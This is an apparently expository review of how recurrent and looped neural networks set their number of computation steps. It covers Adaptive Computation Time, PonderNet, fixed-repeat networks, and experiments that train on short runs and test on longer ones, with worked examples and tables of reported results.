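In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't given a correct answer for each observation. It acts and collects rewards, and training makes an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. But the timing is just as rigid, because the agent takes one action per observation. As recently as February 2026, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues wrote in *On the Role of Iterative Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that agents typically spend a fixed amount of computation however hard the decision is. The researchers list as a limitation that their own agents use the same number of ticks in every state.

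An agent of this kind can get more ticks only by letting environment steps pass, which usually reduces its reward. Ghugare and colleagues tested their agents on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. The agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the target pattern. Three idle steps therefore lose 3 points and, ignoring discounting, are worthwhile only if they shorten the rest of the solution by more than three moves.

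Discounting has a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse an agent that can either act on the world or take a "thought action", which changes only an internal thought state, earns nothing and uses up one step. If the agent thinks for $k$ steps and its thought state changes from $\tau$ to $\tau'$, the value of being in state $s$ becomes

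$$v(s, \tau) = \gamma^k \, v(s, \tau')$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps of thinking are worthwhile only if they raise the value of what follows by more than 37%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 3%.

They also prove that an optimal policy never thinks, because it could take the same action immediately and avoid the delay. But the proof lets a policy be any assignment of actions to states, including a table with the right first move for every possible maze. A network with limited computation per step can't generally represent such a table. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, for policies with a time limit, there are decision problems in which every policy under a tighter limit earns arbitrarily less reward than the best policy under a looser one, provided that the ratio between the limits grows faster than the logarithm of the looser one. The two results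 are compatible because the first allows a policy that already contains the answer, while an agent with limited computation may need to think to work it out. Ghugare and colleagues' theorem doesn't show how common such problems are.

### Four ways to set the number

The most common arrangement has been one tick per output. *Variable Computation in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reported that most recurrent models took in inputs at a constant rate and did the same amount of computation at each step. An experimenter can instead choose a larger fixed number of ticks, as Guez and colleagues did.

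Another option is to draw the number of ticks at random during training, so that the network learns to give a usable answer at many depths. Wu and colleagues trained one of their looped models this way, with an average of eight ticks. Someone still has to choose the number when the model is in use, and the model works well only near the depths that training sampled often. Wu and colleagues' model rarely trained with three ticks or fewer and was weak at those depths. When they retrained it with smaller numbers of ticks, it did nearly as well at three ticks as a model that had always trained at about that depth.

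The remaining option is to learn the number of steps with a halting unit. Recent looped language models do this, so fixed timing is no longer universal. Language models that reason in text before answering also vary how much they compute. But a halting mechanism affects training as well as running time. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that it determines which depths receive supervision.

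Suppose 90% of mazes need 3 ticks and 10% need 30, and the network has learned a procedure that solves every maze if it has enough ticks. If the network stopped as soon as it had solved each maze, it would take $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 30 = 5.7$ ticks on average.

| Number of ticks | Mazes solved | Average ticks per maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Fixed at 3 | 90% | 3 |
| Fixed at 30 | 100% | 30 |
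| Random from 1 to 30, in use as well as in training | 84% | 15.5 |
| Ideal variable stopping, one maze at a time | 100% | 5.7 |
| Ideal variable stopping, batches of 32 | 100% | 29.1 |

Moving the fixed deadline from 3 ticks to 30 adds 270 ticks of computation for every additional maze solved, because the easy mazes get the extra ticks too. Variable stopping adds 27. Most of that advantage disappears when mazes are run in batches, since 97% of random batches of 32 contain at least one hard maze, and the easy mazes have to wait for it. A computer could avoid the wait by replacing each finished maze with a new one. Wu and colleagues describe a similar scheme for looped models but didn't test it. The scheme is possible because every tick uses the same weights.

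The example also assumes that some inputs need ten times as many ticks as others and that the halting unit can identify them. Real differences may be much smaller. *RecurTrace* (2026) adds a halting unit to a looped model. In one test, the model ran for an average of 3.10 ticks on hard items and 2.50 on easy ones.

### What the network can compute and what it can learn

A deadline limits what the network can compute before it answers. Ghugare and colleagues found signs of this limit in a box-moving game similar to Sokoban. An agent that uses more ticks might do better because it explores better and collects more useful experience. To test this, they trained a second, passive agent on the first agent's experience. When the active agent ran for one tick and the passive agent for five, the passive agent did far better, even though all its data came from an agent that earned little reward. A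 one-tick passive agent trained on a five-tick agent's data did worse than a one-tick agent that collected its own. Learning from another agent's experience is harder in general, which may explain part of this last result, but most of the benefit of extra ticks in this game seems to have come from what the network could compute with the same data.

A deadline also affects which computations the network can learn. Suppose a search takes ten ticks, and its partial results don't help to choose a move. If training reads the output after three ticks, learning the first three ticks of the search doesn't lower the loss. Learning a rule of thumb that improves the guess by the third tick does, so training favours the rule. Running the trained network for ten ticks doesn't produce the search, because learning part of it never lowered the loss.

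This limit is weaker if partial results are useful. A network that improves a route a little with each tick has a better answer after three ticks than after one, so training rewards the improvement step even when runs are short. Training can then produce a procedure that continues to work beyond the deadline. Fixed timing therefore discourages computations that are useful only once they finish, but still allows gradual correction.

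Wu and colleagues' results show that a network's performance depends strongly on which outputs were scored during training. Some of their models trained on a weighted average of the states from all eight ticks. Reading the answer from the eighth state alone raised these models' error by about 0.2 bits per byte, even though their computation was the same. For comparison, the gap between the smallest and largest models was only 0.24. Other models, which trained with a separate score for every tick, showed no increase in error.

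Free timing doesn't remove the learning problem, and can make it worse. In the models with separate scores, the halting unit's probabilities determined how much each tick counted, so training mainly improved the ticks at which the unit already tended to stop. These models became good at stopping early only when Wu and colleagues added a strong penalty that favoured early stops. Conversely, a halting unit that settles on stopping early would presumably give later ticks little chance to improve.

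Hanna and Corrado found a similar dependence in reinforcement learning. They prove that an improvement step adds a thought action only if the new thought state already leads to better results under the agent's current policy. Until an agent's extra steps produce something useful, they only delay it. In their small grid world, an agent can emit signals that don't affect the world. Agents that had already learned to associate the signals with walking to particular corners used them to learn a two-corner task faster. Agents that started from scratch failed whether or not they could use the signals. That failure is weak evidence, because the reward required complete success, which was nearly impossible to achieve by chance.

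A larger fixed number of ticks partly avoids this trap, because the network has to run the extra ticks and training adjusts what it does in all of them, even before they are useful. Ghugare and colleagues trained agents from scratch, and performance on their hardest tasks rose by up to eight times when the number of ticks increased from one to ten. Their results therefore show that requiring a late output can train a network to use ticks that it might never have used if it had set the number itself.

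### When the deadline matters less

The hidden state persists between moves, so an agent with three ticks per move can work on one plan for thirty ticks by its tenth move. The deadline therefore does almost no harm when early mistakes are easy to undo. In Lights Out, pressing a switch twice restores the pattern, so a poor first move wastes only a few steps. But in Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable before the agent has had enough ticks to detect the mistake. Learning to spread planning across moves also requires a training signal that passes between moves, and truncating the backward pass may remove that signal.

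Ghugare and colleagues measured when time matters by making a five-tick agent temporarily use a one-tick policy. The loss of reward peaked in the first half of an episode and fell toward zero once most of the boxes were in place. Using the same number of ticks for every move therefore gives too few to the opening and too many to the end. In *Learning to Plan Without a Planner*, a short workshop paper from 2016, Andreas, Stern and Klein instead gave an agent a fixed thinking phase before its first move. In a maze task, an agent with eight layers of thinking at the start and four layers for each move scored 68.2. Agents without the thinking phase scored 59.2 with eight layers per move and 46.8 with twelve. But these agents carried nothing forward between moves, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could have matched the first agent's score with a persistent hidden state. Andreas and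 colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

A large fixed number of ticks may also be enough if the hardest inputs need a known, manageable number and extra ticks don't make the answers to easy inputs worse. In Ghugare and colleagues' box-moving tasks, performance often peaked at five ticks. Wu and colleagues found that a language model trained for three ticks was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained for eight. Their best learned stopping method did not beat a model that always ran for that method's average number of ticks. Varying the number of ticks saves little computation when most inputs need about the same amount.

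*RecurTrace* found a case where setting a higher fixed number of ticks lowered the score. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, its model scored 54.7% with two ticks, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. Learned stopping beat the two-tick score by 2.2 percentage points with a similar amount of computation, although it needed a minimum of two ticks to avoid collapsing. The difference from Wu and colleagues' result may come from the task, since mathematical problems probably vary more in difficulty than predicting the next piece of ordinary text does. A fixed number also becomes impractical when a few inputs need far more time than the rest. If one maze in a thousand needed 3,000 ticks, it would add only about 3 ticks to the average if each maze ran only as long as it needed, but a fixed deadline late enough to solve it would give every maze 3,000 ticks.

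An agent may also take actions that give it more time to compute, as some Sokoban agents do by pacing. This works only if the agent has a harmless move available, its hidden state persists through that move, and the gain from more computation exceeds the step penalty and the discounting of later rewards. The situation must also stay the same in the meantime, as it does in a board game but not in traffic. A network that classifies a single image has no such moves, so it can't extend its deadline. For a game-playing agent, fixing the number of ticks per move fixes the time for a whole decision only if delaying is impossible or not worthwhile.

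## Experiments in which a network learns when to stop

In 2016 Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), a method that lets a recurrent network learn when to stop. The network keeps updating on the same input until the values of an extra output, the halting unit, add up to about 1, and then produces its answer. The experiments that followed, most of them between 2016 and 2021, used small networks and artificial tasks. They leave little doubt that extra updates help on such tasks, but it is much less clear whether letting the network set the number of updates also helps.

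### How Adaptive Computation Time works

When an input arrives, the network runs one tick on it, and then further ticks on the same input. A flag marks the first tick, because otherwise the network could not distinguish two identical inputs in a row from more time on one of them. After tick $n$, the halting unit reads the hidden state $s_n$ and produces

$$h_n = \sigma(W_h s_n + b_h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first tick $N$ where the running total reaches a threshold:

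$$N = \min\{n : h_1 + \dots + h_n \geq 1 - \epsilon\}$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Without $\epsilon$, the network would always take at least two ticks, because the logistic function never reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights. Each tick before the last has weight $h_n$, and the last tick gets the remainder, which makes the weights add up to exactly 1:

$$R = 1 - (h_1 + \dots + h_{N-1})$$

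The network's answer is the weighted average of the outputs from all its ticks, and the hidden state it carries to the next input is the weighted average of all the hidden states.

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.1, so the network stops after three ticks. The remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose also that the output is the probability that a maze's exit lies to the left, and that it is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three ticks. The final output is the weighted sum, 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.54 = 0.71.

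*Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) applied adaptive computation to a language task and described the method as a differentiable version of a while loop, which repeats an operation until some condition holds.

The ponder cost of an input is $N + R$, which is 3.6 in the example. Training minimises the ordinary loss $L$ plus the total ponder cost over all the inputs in the sequence, multiplied by a time penalty $\tau$:

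$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_t \left( N(t) + R(t) \right)$$

The cost includes $R$ because $N$ is a whole number, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Raising $h_1$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the remainder to 0.5 and the cost to 3.5. The cost changes smoothly like this only while $N$ stays the same. Once $h_1$ reaches 0.69, the first two values add up to 0.99, the network stops after two ticks, and the cost drops abruptly from about 3.01 to 2.31. Graves calculates the gradient as if these jumps did not exist. (An earlier version of his paper described the cost as smooth, and colleagues pointed out the mistake.) Ignoring the jump does little harm in this example because the jump and the slope both lower the cost as $h_1$ rises.

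The gradient also reveals what the halting unit can learn. For any tick before the last, Graves derives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}(s_n - s_N) - \tau$$

where $y$ and $s$ are the averaged output and state. The first two terms measure the effect on the loss of moving weight from the last tick to tick $n$. Training therefore lowers an early halting value, which allows a longer run, only if the last tick's result beats the early one by more than the penalty. The comparison never looks beyond tick $N$, so training can't tell whether one more tick would have helped.

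The gradient with respect to the last tick's halting value is zero. So if the network stops after one tick, the halting unit learns nothing from that input, and a network that always stops after one tick may continue to do so. Graves started training with $b_h = 1$, which puts the halting values near 0.73, so an untrained network takes about two ticks.

The averaging is the most questionable part of the design. If the hidden state represents a route to the right after the first tick and a route to the left after the third, the average may represent neither. Graves assumed that states and outputs would be roughly linear, so that averaging two states would also average what they represent. He also expected training to put nearly all the weight on one tick, which would make the assumption unnecessary.

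In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) tested image classifiers trained with ACT, in which each step was a layer with its own weights. Accuracy fell by at least 5% when they used only the output of the first layer whose halting value exceeded 0.5, which shows that the networks relied on ACT's weighted average of the layers' outputs.

In *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Klabjan (2018) objected that a single averaged state carries too little information forward. Their network keeps a separate state for each tick and learns how to combine them for the next input. On three samples of market price data, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was on average 14.1% higher than a plain RNN's, compared with 6.3% for ACT. They also took the answer from the last tick alone and scored every tick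 during training, so the gain may not come from the separate states.

### Graves's five tasks

Graves trained 20 networks for each of many values of the time penalty. On the four artificial tasks, he counted a sequence as wrong if it contained any mistake.

In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once and must tell whether the number of 1s among them is odd. Between 1 and 64 of the entries are 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. A plain network with 128 hidden units, which answered after one tick without using its recurrent connection, got almost 40% of the examples wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of ticks grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries. When the penalty was too high, the number of ticks stayed flat and the error rose sharply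 as the examples got harder.

The logic task requires the network to apply up to ten logical operations, such as AND and OR, one after another, and to carry the result to the next input. Without ACT, an LSTM got about 20% of the sequences wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.01 or less, the error was close to zero. But some networks spent more than ten ticks on a single operation, so the number of ticks was not a reliable measure of how much work a problem required.

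In the addition task, the network keeps a running total of up to five numbers, each with up to five digits. Networks with ACT solved the task at every penalty Graves tried. The most efficient networks took about one more tick for each extra digit, as expected for long addition.

ACT helped less with sorting, where it reduced the error from about 12% to about 6%, and it added much more computation. The best networks did roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT. Most of the extra ticks came near the end of the list, when the network had received nearly all the numbers it had to compare.

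The last task was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, and ACT made little difference to the error. The networks used extra ticks at the spaces between words and even more at commas and full stops, but none on random identification numbers, which are hard to predict however much computation is used. A halting unit can thus learn where computation is useful, rather than just where the prediction is uncertain.

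*Variable Computation in Recurrent Neural Networks* explored a different way to use less computation on easy text. Its networks always run one tick per input, but they vary how much of the hidden state they update. A small scheduler outputs a fraction $m_t$, and the network updates that fraction of its units and copies the others forward. The computation needed for an update grows with the square of the number of units, so updating half of them takes a quarter of the computation.

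On a collection of Irish folk tunes, a 500-unit network of this kind used as much computation as a plain 233-unit network. It predicted the next note better than a plain 250-unit network, with a perplexity of 8.51 against 8.70 (lower is better). On average, it updated 14% of its state at bar lines and 46% at other symbols. Updating only part of the state saves computation but adds no serial depth, because each input still gets a single update. Without a target for $m_t$ and a gradual shift from soft to sharp choices, training produced a network that updated its whole state at every step.

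### The price of a tick

Graves names the method's sensitivity to the penalty $\tau$ as a weakness. Networks learned parity faster and more accurately with low penalties, but needed fewer training examples to learn addition with higher ones. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) later had more trouble than Graves did. In *PonderNet*, they repeated the parity task with 20 penalties and ten runs of each. ACT solved the task at only a few settings, and even there the results varied widely between runs.

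The form of the penalty also matters. Graves considered treating $h_n$ as the probability of stopping at tick $n$, given that the network has reached it, and penalizing the expected number of ticks, but he reports that networks learned to "cheat".

Suppose a network's halting value is 0.98 on the first tick, zero on ticks 2 to 9, and 0.9 on the tenth. The running total stays below 0.99 until the tenth tick, so the network runs all ten. The probability of stopping at the tenth is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, so the expected number of ticks is 0.98 × 1 + 0.018 × 10 = 1.16. The tenth tick also has a weight of only 0.018 in the averaged output, but the network can offset this by making the tenth tick's values hundreds of times larger than the first tick's. It can then use all ten ticks while being penalized for only about one. ACT's own penalty prevents this because $N$ counts every tick, so the penalty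 for the same run would be 10.02.

### Halting as a probability

The loophole exists because the network averages its outputs before training scores them. PonderNet keeps the idea of a probability of stopping but scores each tick's answer separately. The halting unit's value $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at tick $n$ if the network hasn't stopped already, so the overall probability of stopping there is

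$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

With the same three halting values as before, the probabilities are 0.1, then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. ACT would stop at this point, but here the network still has a 0.189 probability of continuing. In training, the network keeps running until the probabilities add up to more than 0.95. In use, after each tick it stops with probability $\lambda_n$, and it gives the answer from the tick where it stops.

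The training loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \, \ell(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

where $\ell(y, \hat{y}_n)$ is the error of the answer at tick $n$. A network that put 0.98 of its probability on a worthless first answer would now pay for it in full, however large it made the later outputs.

The second term replaces the ponder cost. It measures how far the network's stopping probabilities are from a prior, a distribution that the experimenter chooses in advance. Under the prior, the chance of stopping, $\lambda_p$, is the same at each tick the network reaches. If $\lambda_p$ is 0.2, the probabilities of stopping at the first, second and third ticks are 20%, 16% and 12.8%, and the average run lasts five ticks. The term discourages very long runs. It also encourages the network to give every tick some chance of being the last, so that training continues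 to test and improve several stopping times.

Figurnov and colleagues had used the same kind of prior four years earlier. They treated the number of steps as a hidden random variable and showed that ACT could be seen as a rough approximation to their model. Their method was cleaner than ACT and matched its trade-off between accuracy and computation on image classification, but it did not make the classifiers more accurate. After training, the network could simply stop computing when the halting value exceeded 0.5, with little loss of accuracy.

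On the parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer ticks. It was also much less sensitive to its settings, failing only with a prior of $\lambda_p = 0.9$, which corresponds to about one tick. When the prior averaged ten ticks, the networks learned to use about three.

Banino and colleagues then used 96-element inputs, training on examples with 1 to 48 nonzero entries and testing on examples with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, and its average number of ticks rose to about five, while ACT did no better than guessing. This result doesn't establish that networks can run usefully for longer than they did in training, because training allowed up to 20 ticks. Other experiments tested that more directly.

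The other results are harder to interpret. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks based on short stories, a transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for a Universal Transformer, which uses the same architecture with ACT. The variation between runs was several times larger than this difference. Banino and colleagues also report that PonderNet took 1,658 steps to solve all the tasks, while the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

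A clearer difference appeared in a test of inference. The network learns that image A goes with B and that B goes with C, and must work out that A goes with C. PonderNet scored 97.86% on the inferred pairs and the Universal Transformer 85.60%, although both scored between 97% and 99% on the pairs shown directly. MEMO, a network designed for this task, scored 98.26%. The Universal Transformer and MEMO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

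On tasks with many inputs in a row, PonderNet would have to calculate the loss for every combination of stopping times. Five inputs with ten possible stopping times each have 100,000 combinations. ACT avoids this by passing a single averaged state from each input to the next. Banino and colleagues suggest making one stopping decision for the whole sequence, since networks with attention, such as transformers, can process it all at once. Later researchers added halting mechanisms to vision networks, as in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), and to language models, as in *Learning to Ponder* (2025).

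### Repeating the input a fixed number of times

Graves compared networks that chose their number of ticks with networks that had only one tick. His experiments therefore can't show whether an improvement came from choosing the number of ticks or from having more of them.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added the missing comparison with a network that has no halting unit. Their Repeat-RNN processes each input a fixed number of times, with the same flag marking the first tick, and computes its output from the final state. They trained it on parity and addition, and counted a task as solved when accuracy reached 98%.

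| Network | Parity: training steps to solve | Parity: average ticks | Addition: training steps to solve | Addition: average ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not solved | 1.00 | not solved | 1.00 |
| ACT, penalty 0.1 | not solved | 1.00 | not solved | 1.01 |
| ACT, penalty 0.01 | 53,000 | 1.81 | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| ACT, penalty 0.005 | 356,000 | 2.03 | 988,000 | 6.74 |
| ACT, penalty 0.001 | 55,000 | 2.04 | not solved | 11.91 |
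| Repeat, 2 ticks | 22,000 | 2.00 | not solved | 2.00 |
| Repeat, 3 ticks | 49,000 | 3.00 | 997,000 | 3.00 |
| Repeat, 5 ticks | 27,000 | 5.00 | 514,000 | 5.00 |
| Repeat, 8 ticks | 26,000 | 8.00 | 576,000 | 8.00 |

A network with two fixed ticks solved parity with less than half the training that ACT needed at its best setting, though ACT averaged slightly less than two ticks. On addition, a network with five fixed ticks used almost the same amount of computation per number as ACT with a penalty of 0.01, and it learned in 43% fewer training steps. This is the fairest comparison in the table, and learning when to stop brought no benefit in it. A network with three fixed ticks also solved addition, using fewer ticks than any successful ACT network.

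A fixed number of ticks has to suit the task, since two were enough for parity but not for addition. Fojo and colleagues point out that ACT's penalty also has to suit the task, and that a number of ticks is easier to understand than a penalty. With too many ticks, accuracy rose and then fell late in training. They suspect this happened because gradients grew out of control over the longer sequences.

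These results support only a limited conclusion. Fojo and colleagues give one figure for each setting, without the variation between runs, and other researchers found that ACT's results vary a great deal. Besides having fixed timing, the Repeat-RNN differs from ACT in using only the last state. ACT blends all the states, and this blending may have slowed it down. A variable number of ticks also has little room to improve results on either task. The numbers to be added have at most five digits, so five ticks allow one per digit, and extra ticks on easy inputs only waste some computation.

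Still, the result removes most of the support that parity and addition had seemed to give to learned stopping. A network with several ticks can learn both tasks when the same network with one tick does not, but this doesn't show that the number of ticks must be learned. Banino and colleagues don't show that it must either, because they compared PonderNet's accuracy on parity with ACT's, not with that of a network running three or five fixed ticks.

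### More ticks, or the right number of ticks

Extra ticks let a network compute more before it answers. Learning when to stop can reduce the average computation per input, but it can improve the answers only if no single number of ticks works well for every input. Testing whether learned stopping helps therefore requires comparing the adaptive network with one that runs for a fixed number of ticks, about as many as the adaptive network uses.

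*Beyond Memorization* (2025) includes such a test, mostly with small transformers. Its task uses cellular automata, in which a hidden rule determines each cell in a row from that cell and its neighbours in the previous row. The network sees ten rows of 20 cells and must predict the row $k$ steps after the last one, without writing down the rows in between. The test rules never appear in training, so the network has to infer the rule and then apply it $k$ times. An ordinary four-layer transformer predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 40% for two steps ahead and below 25% for three or four.

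Adding ACT improved two-step prediction but not three- or four-step prediction when training scored only the final row. To test whether the adaptive timing was responsible, the researchers also trained networks with exactly three repetitions, the most that the ACT networks used on average. With training on the final row alone, fixed repetitions improved the ordinary transformer's predictions two and three steps ahead, but a transformer with a recurrent memory did worse with them than with ACT at two steps. When training also scored the intermediate rows, fixed repetitions did worse than ACT for both networks. Seven years after the work of Fojo and colleagues, adapting the number of repetitions helped in some cases but not in others, depending on the network and on which rows training scored.

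*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes a simple way to choose the number of ticks without learning to choose it. The network trains with a fixed number of ticks and, in use, stops once its confidence in its answer passes a threshold. But the paper's own networks always run every tick and learn how much weight to give each tick's prediction. Their average tick therefore measures how much the answer depends on late computation, not a reduction in computation.

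### What these tasks can show about planning

None of Graves's tasks requires the network to choose between courses of action. Parity, logic and addition can each be solved step by step, without generating and comparing alternatives. Sorting requires comparing numbers, but not plans. Some bAbI questions require a route between two places as the answer, but Banino and colleagues treated each complete answer, such as "north, west", as a single label. With four directions and two moves, the network only has to pick one of at most 16 labels.

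Parity may not require a long computation. Graves chose it to test whether a network could learn a sequential procedure, such as flipping a switch at every 1. But Fojo and colleagues' networks solved it in two ticks, and their 128 hidden units are exactly enough to do this by counting the 1s in parallel. On the first tick, 64 units each detect whether one entry is a 1. On the second tick, the other 64 units take input from the first group, and each becomes active if the count has reached its own threshold (at least one, at least two, and so on up to 64). If the output adds the odd-numbered units in the second group and subtracts the even-numbered ones, the result depends only on whether the count is odd. Nobody showed that the trained networks worked this way, but because they could have, success on parity is not evidence of a long serial procedure.

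The growth in the number of ticks with difficulty is indirect evidence about what the network does. Graves speculated from the tick counts that his parity networks processed the input in chunks and then combined the results. He could not confirm this because he did not look for the partial results in the hidden state.

Predicting a cellular automaton is closer to planning, because a planner also has to work out what each state leads to. ACT let the transformers predict about one more step ahead, but the LSTM failed at multi-step prediction with or without it. *Beyond Memorization* suggests that the LSTM's hidden state was too narrow a bottleneck. Even a network that predicted four steps ahead would follow only one future, while a planner must consider what happens under different actions.

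Learning when to stop is also easier in these tasks than in search. The input shows how many digits a sum has, or how many nonzero entries a parity example has, so a halting unit can learn how long to run without detecting that the computation is finished. Two mazes of the same size can look equally hard even though one needs three ticks and the other thirty. For mazes, the halting unit would have to detect that the network had found a good route, or at least that further search was unlikely to improve it.

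ACT also does little to help a network discover a slow search whose partial results are useless. If the network currently stops after three ticks and its third answer is no better than its first, only the time penalty still influences when it stops, and that favours stopping sooner. PonderNet partly avoids this problem. A prior with an average of ten ticks puts 39% of its probability on the tenth tick and later, so a network that stayed close to the prior would still be trained on those ticks while their answers were poor. With a fixed deadline of ten ticks, all of the training would be on the tenth answer.

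## Experiments that train on short runs and test on longer ones

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every tick, so an experimenter can run it for longer after training than it ever ran during training. This directly tests how far a training deadline limits the network. Extra ticks should let the network solve problems that were too large for the deadline if it learned a step it can repeat, but they should be useless or harmful if it learned a procedure that only works when it stops at the deadline.

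### From easy problems to harder ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, ran this test on three tasks. For prefix sums, the input is a string of bits, and the network must output at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For mazes, it must mark the path between two points in a picture. For chess puzzles, it must find the best move.

Schwarzschild and colleagues used networks with one convolutional layer that reads the input, a block of four layers that repeats at each tick, and three layers that turn the hidden state into an answer. Ten ticks therefore amount to 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. Because all the layers are convolutions, the networks accept inputs of any size. Each network was trained with a fixed number of ticks and compared with feedforward networks that had the same layers but separate weights for each block.

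The networks learned prefix sums on 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings, a recurrent network limited to ten ticks scored 31%, and a feedforward network of the same depth scored 25%. With more ticks than in training, the recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. Extra ticks also let each output draw on more of the input, but that alone does not seem to explain the gain, because feedforward networks with 68 layers could draw on as much of the input as a recurrent network with 16 ticks and still did far worse.

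For mazes, the networks trained on 50,000 9×9 examples and were tested on 13×13 ones, and an answer counted only if it matched the whole path. Networks trained with 20 ticks solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 ticks and over 70% in 25. For chess, the networks trained on 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and were tested on 100,000 harder ones. Extra ticks also helped in chess, but only modestly. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that puzzles that are harder for people may not need more computation.

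In all these tests, the answer came from the tick at which the network was most confident. The output time could therefore vary from input to input, although the training deadline was fixed and the network had no halting unit. The choice of tick mattered because a correct answer sometimes changed on later ticks. In one maze, the network had marked the right path by the seventh tick, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth.

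### Overthinking and two remedies

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of decline overthinking. They trained networks of the 2021 design with 30 ticks on 32-bit strings. On 48-bit strings, accuracy peaked at 94.6% around tick 42 and then fell. Accuracy also fell with extra ticks on 24-bit strings, which are easier than the training examples, so problem difficulty can't be the whole cause.

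One likely cause is that these networks receive the problem only once, before the first tick. From then on, the hidden state has to preserve both the maze and the work done on it. If the hidden state kept 99% of some detail at each tick, 74% would be left after 30 ticks but less than 0.01% after 1,000. Training with a deadline of 30 ticks would hardly penalise this decay.

The first remedy, which Bansal and colleagues call recall, feeds the original input $x$ in again at every tick:

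$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x])$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the hidden state after tick $k$, $r$ is the repeated block, and the square brackets mean that the block receives the old state and the input side by side.

The other remedy changes when training scores the answer. With a maximum of 30 ticks, the procedure for each batch of examples is as follows:

1. Draw a random number $n$ from 0 to 29 and run the network for $n$ ticks, without recording them for the gradient.
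2. Draw a random number $k$ from 1 to $30 - n$, run $k$ more ticks and score the answer.
3. Run the network separately for all 30 ticks and score that answer too.
4. Adjust the weights to lower a mixture of the two losses, $(1-\alpha)L_{30} + \alpha L_{n+k}$.

Suppose a network computes in an internal code for 29 ticks and converts the result into a path on the 30th. If training always scores the output at tick 30, the network gets a perfect score. With $n = 12$ and $k = 5$, however, training scores it at tick 17, when its output is still unreadable. The next batch may be scored at tick 9 or tick 26. Counting ticks wouldn't let the network predict which one is the last, so it does best if its answer is usable at every tick.

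Discarding the gradient from the first $n$ ticks adds to this pressure. Training can't adjust the step so that those ticks set up a special operation later. It can only change the step so that the last $k$ ticks improve whatever state they start from. Sometimes that state already contains the solution. If the network solves a maze by tick 10 and $n$ is 25, the remaining ticks must leave the correct path unchanged, which an overthinking network fails to do. The procedure never tests tick 31, so it discourages solutions tied to one deadline but can't exclude them.

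The table gives the peak accuracy of each kind of network. All of them trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes or the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, and the recurrent ones used at most 30 ticks in training.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, fixed timing | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, random timing | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
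| Recall, fixed timing | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recall, random timing | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall made the larger difference on strings and mazes. With recall, networks trained only with a fixed deadline did almost as well on the long strings as those trained with random timing, although they needed about twice as many ticks. Random timing helped more on mazes than on strings, and it also made the maze results far more consistent between runs. The best setting of $\alpha$ for mazes was still only 0.01, which kept 99% of the weight on the answer at tick 30. In chess, the networks reached similar peak accuracies, but only those with both recall and random timing kept their accuracy beyond about 70 ticks. These averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy in training, including a fifth of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks.

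Bansal and colleagues also tried starting every run from scratch and varying only when it ended. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97.1% to 90.3% and varied considerably between runs. In a preliminary test, they weighted errors more heavily the later they occurred, to encourage fast solutions. Those networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 mazes. Pressure to finish early, which a ponder cost also creates, may therefore make it harder to learn a step that stays useful over long runs.

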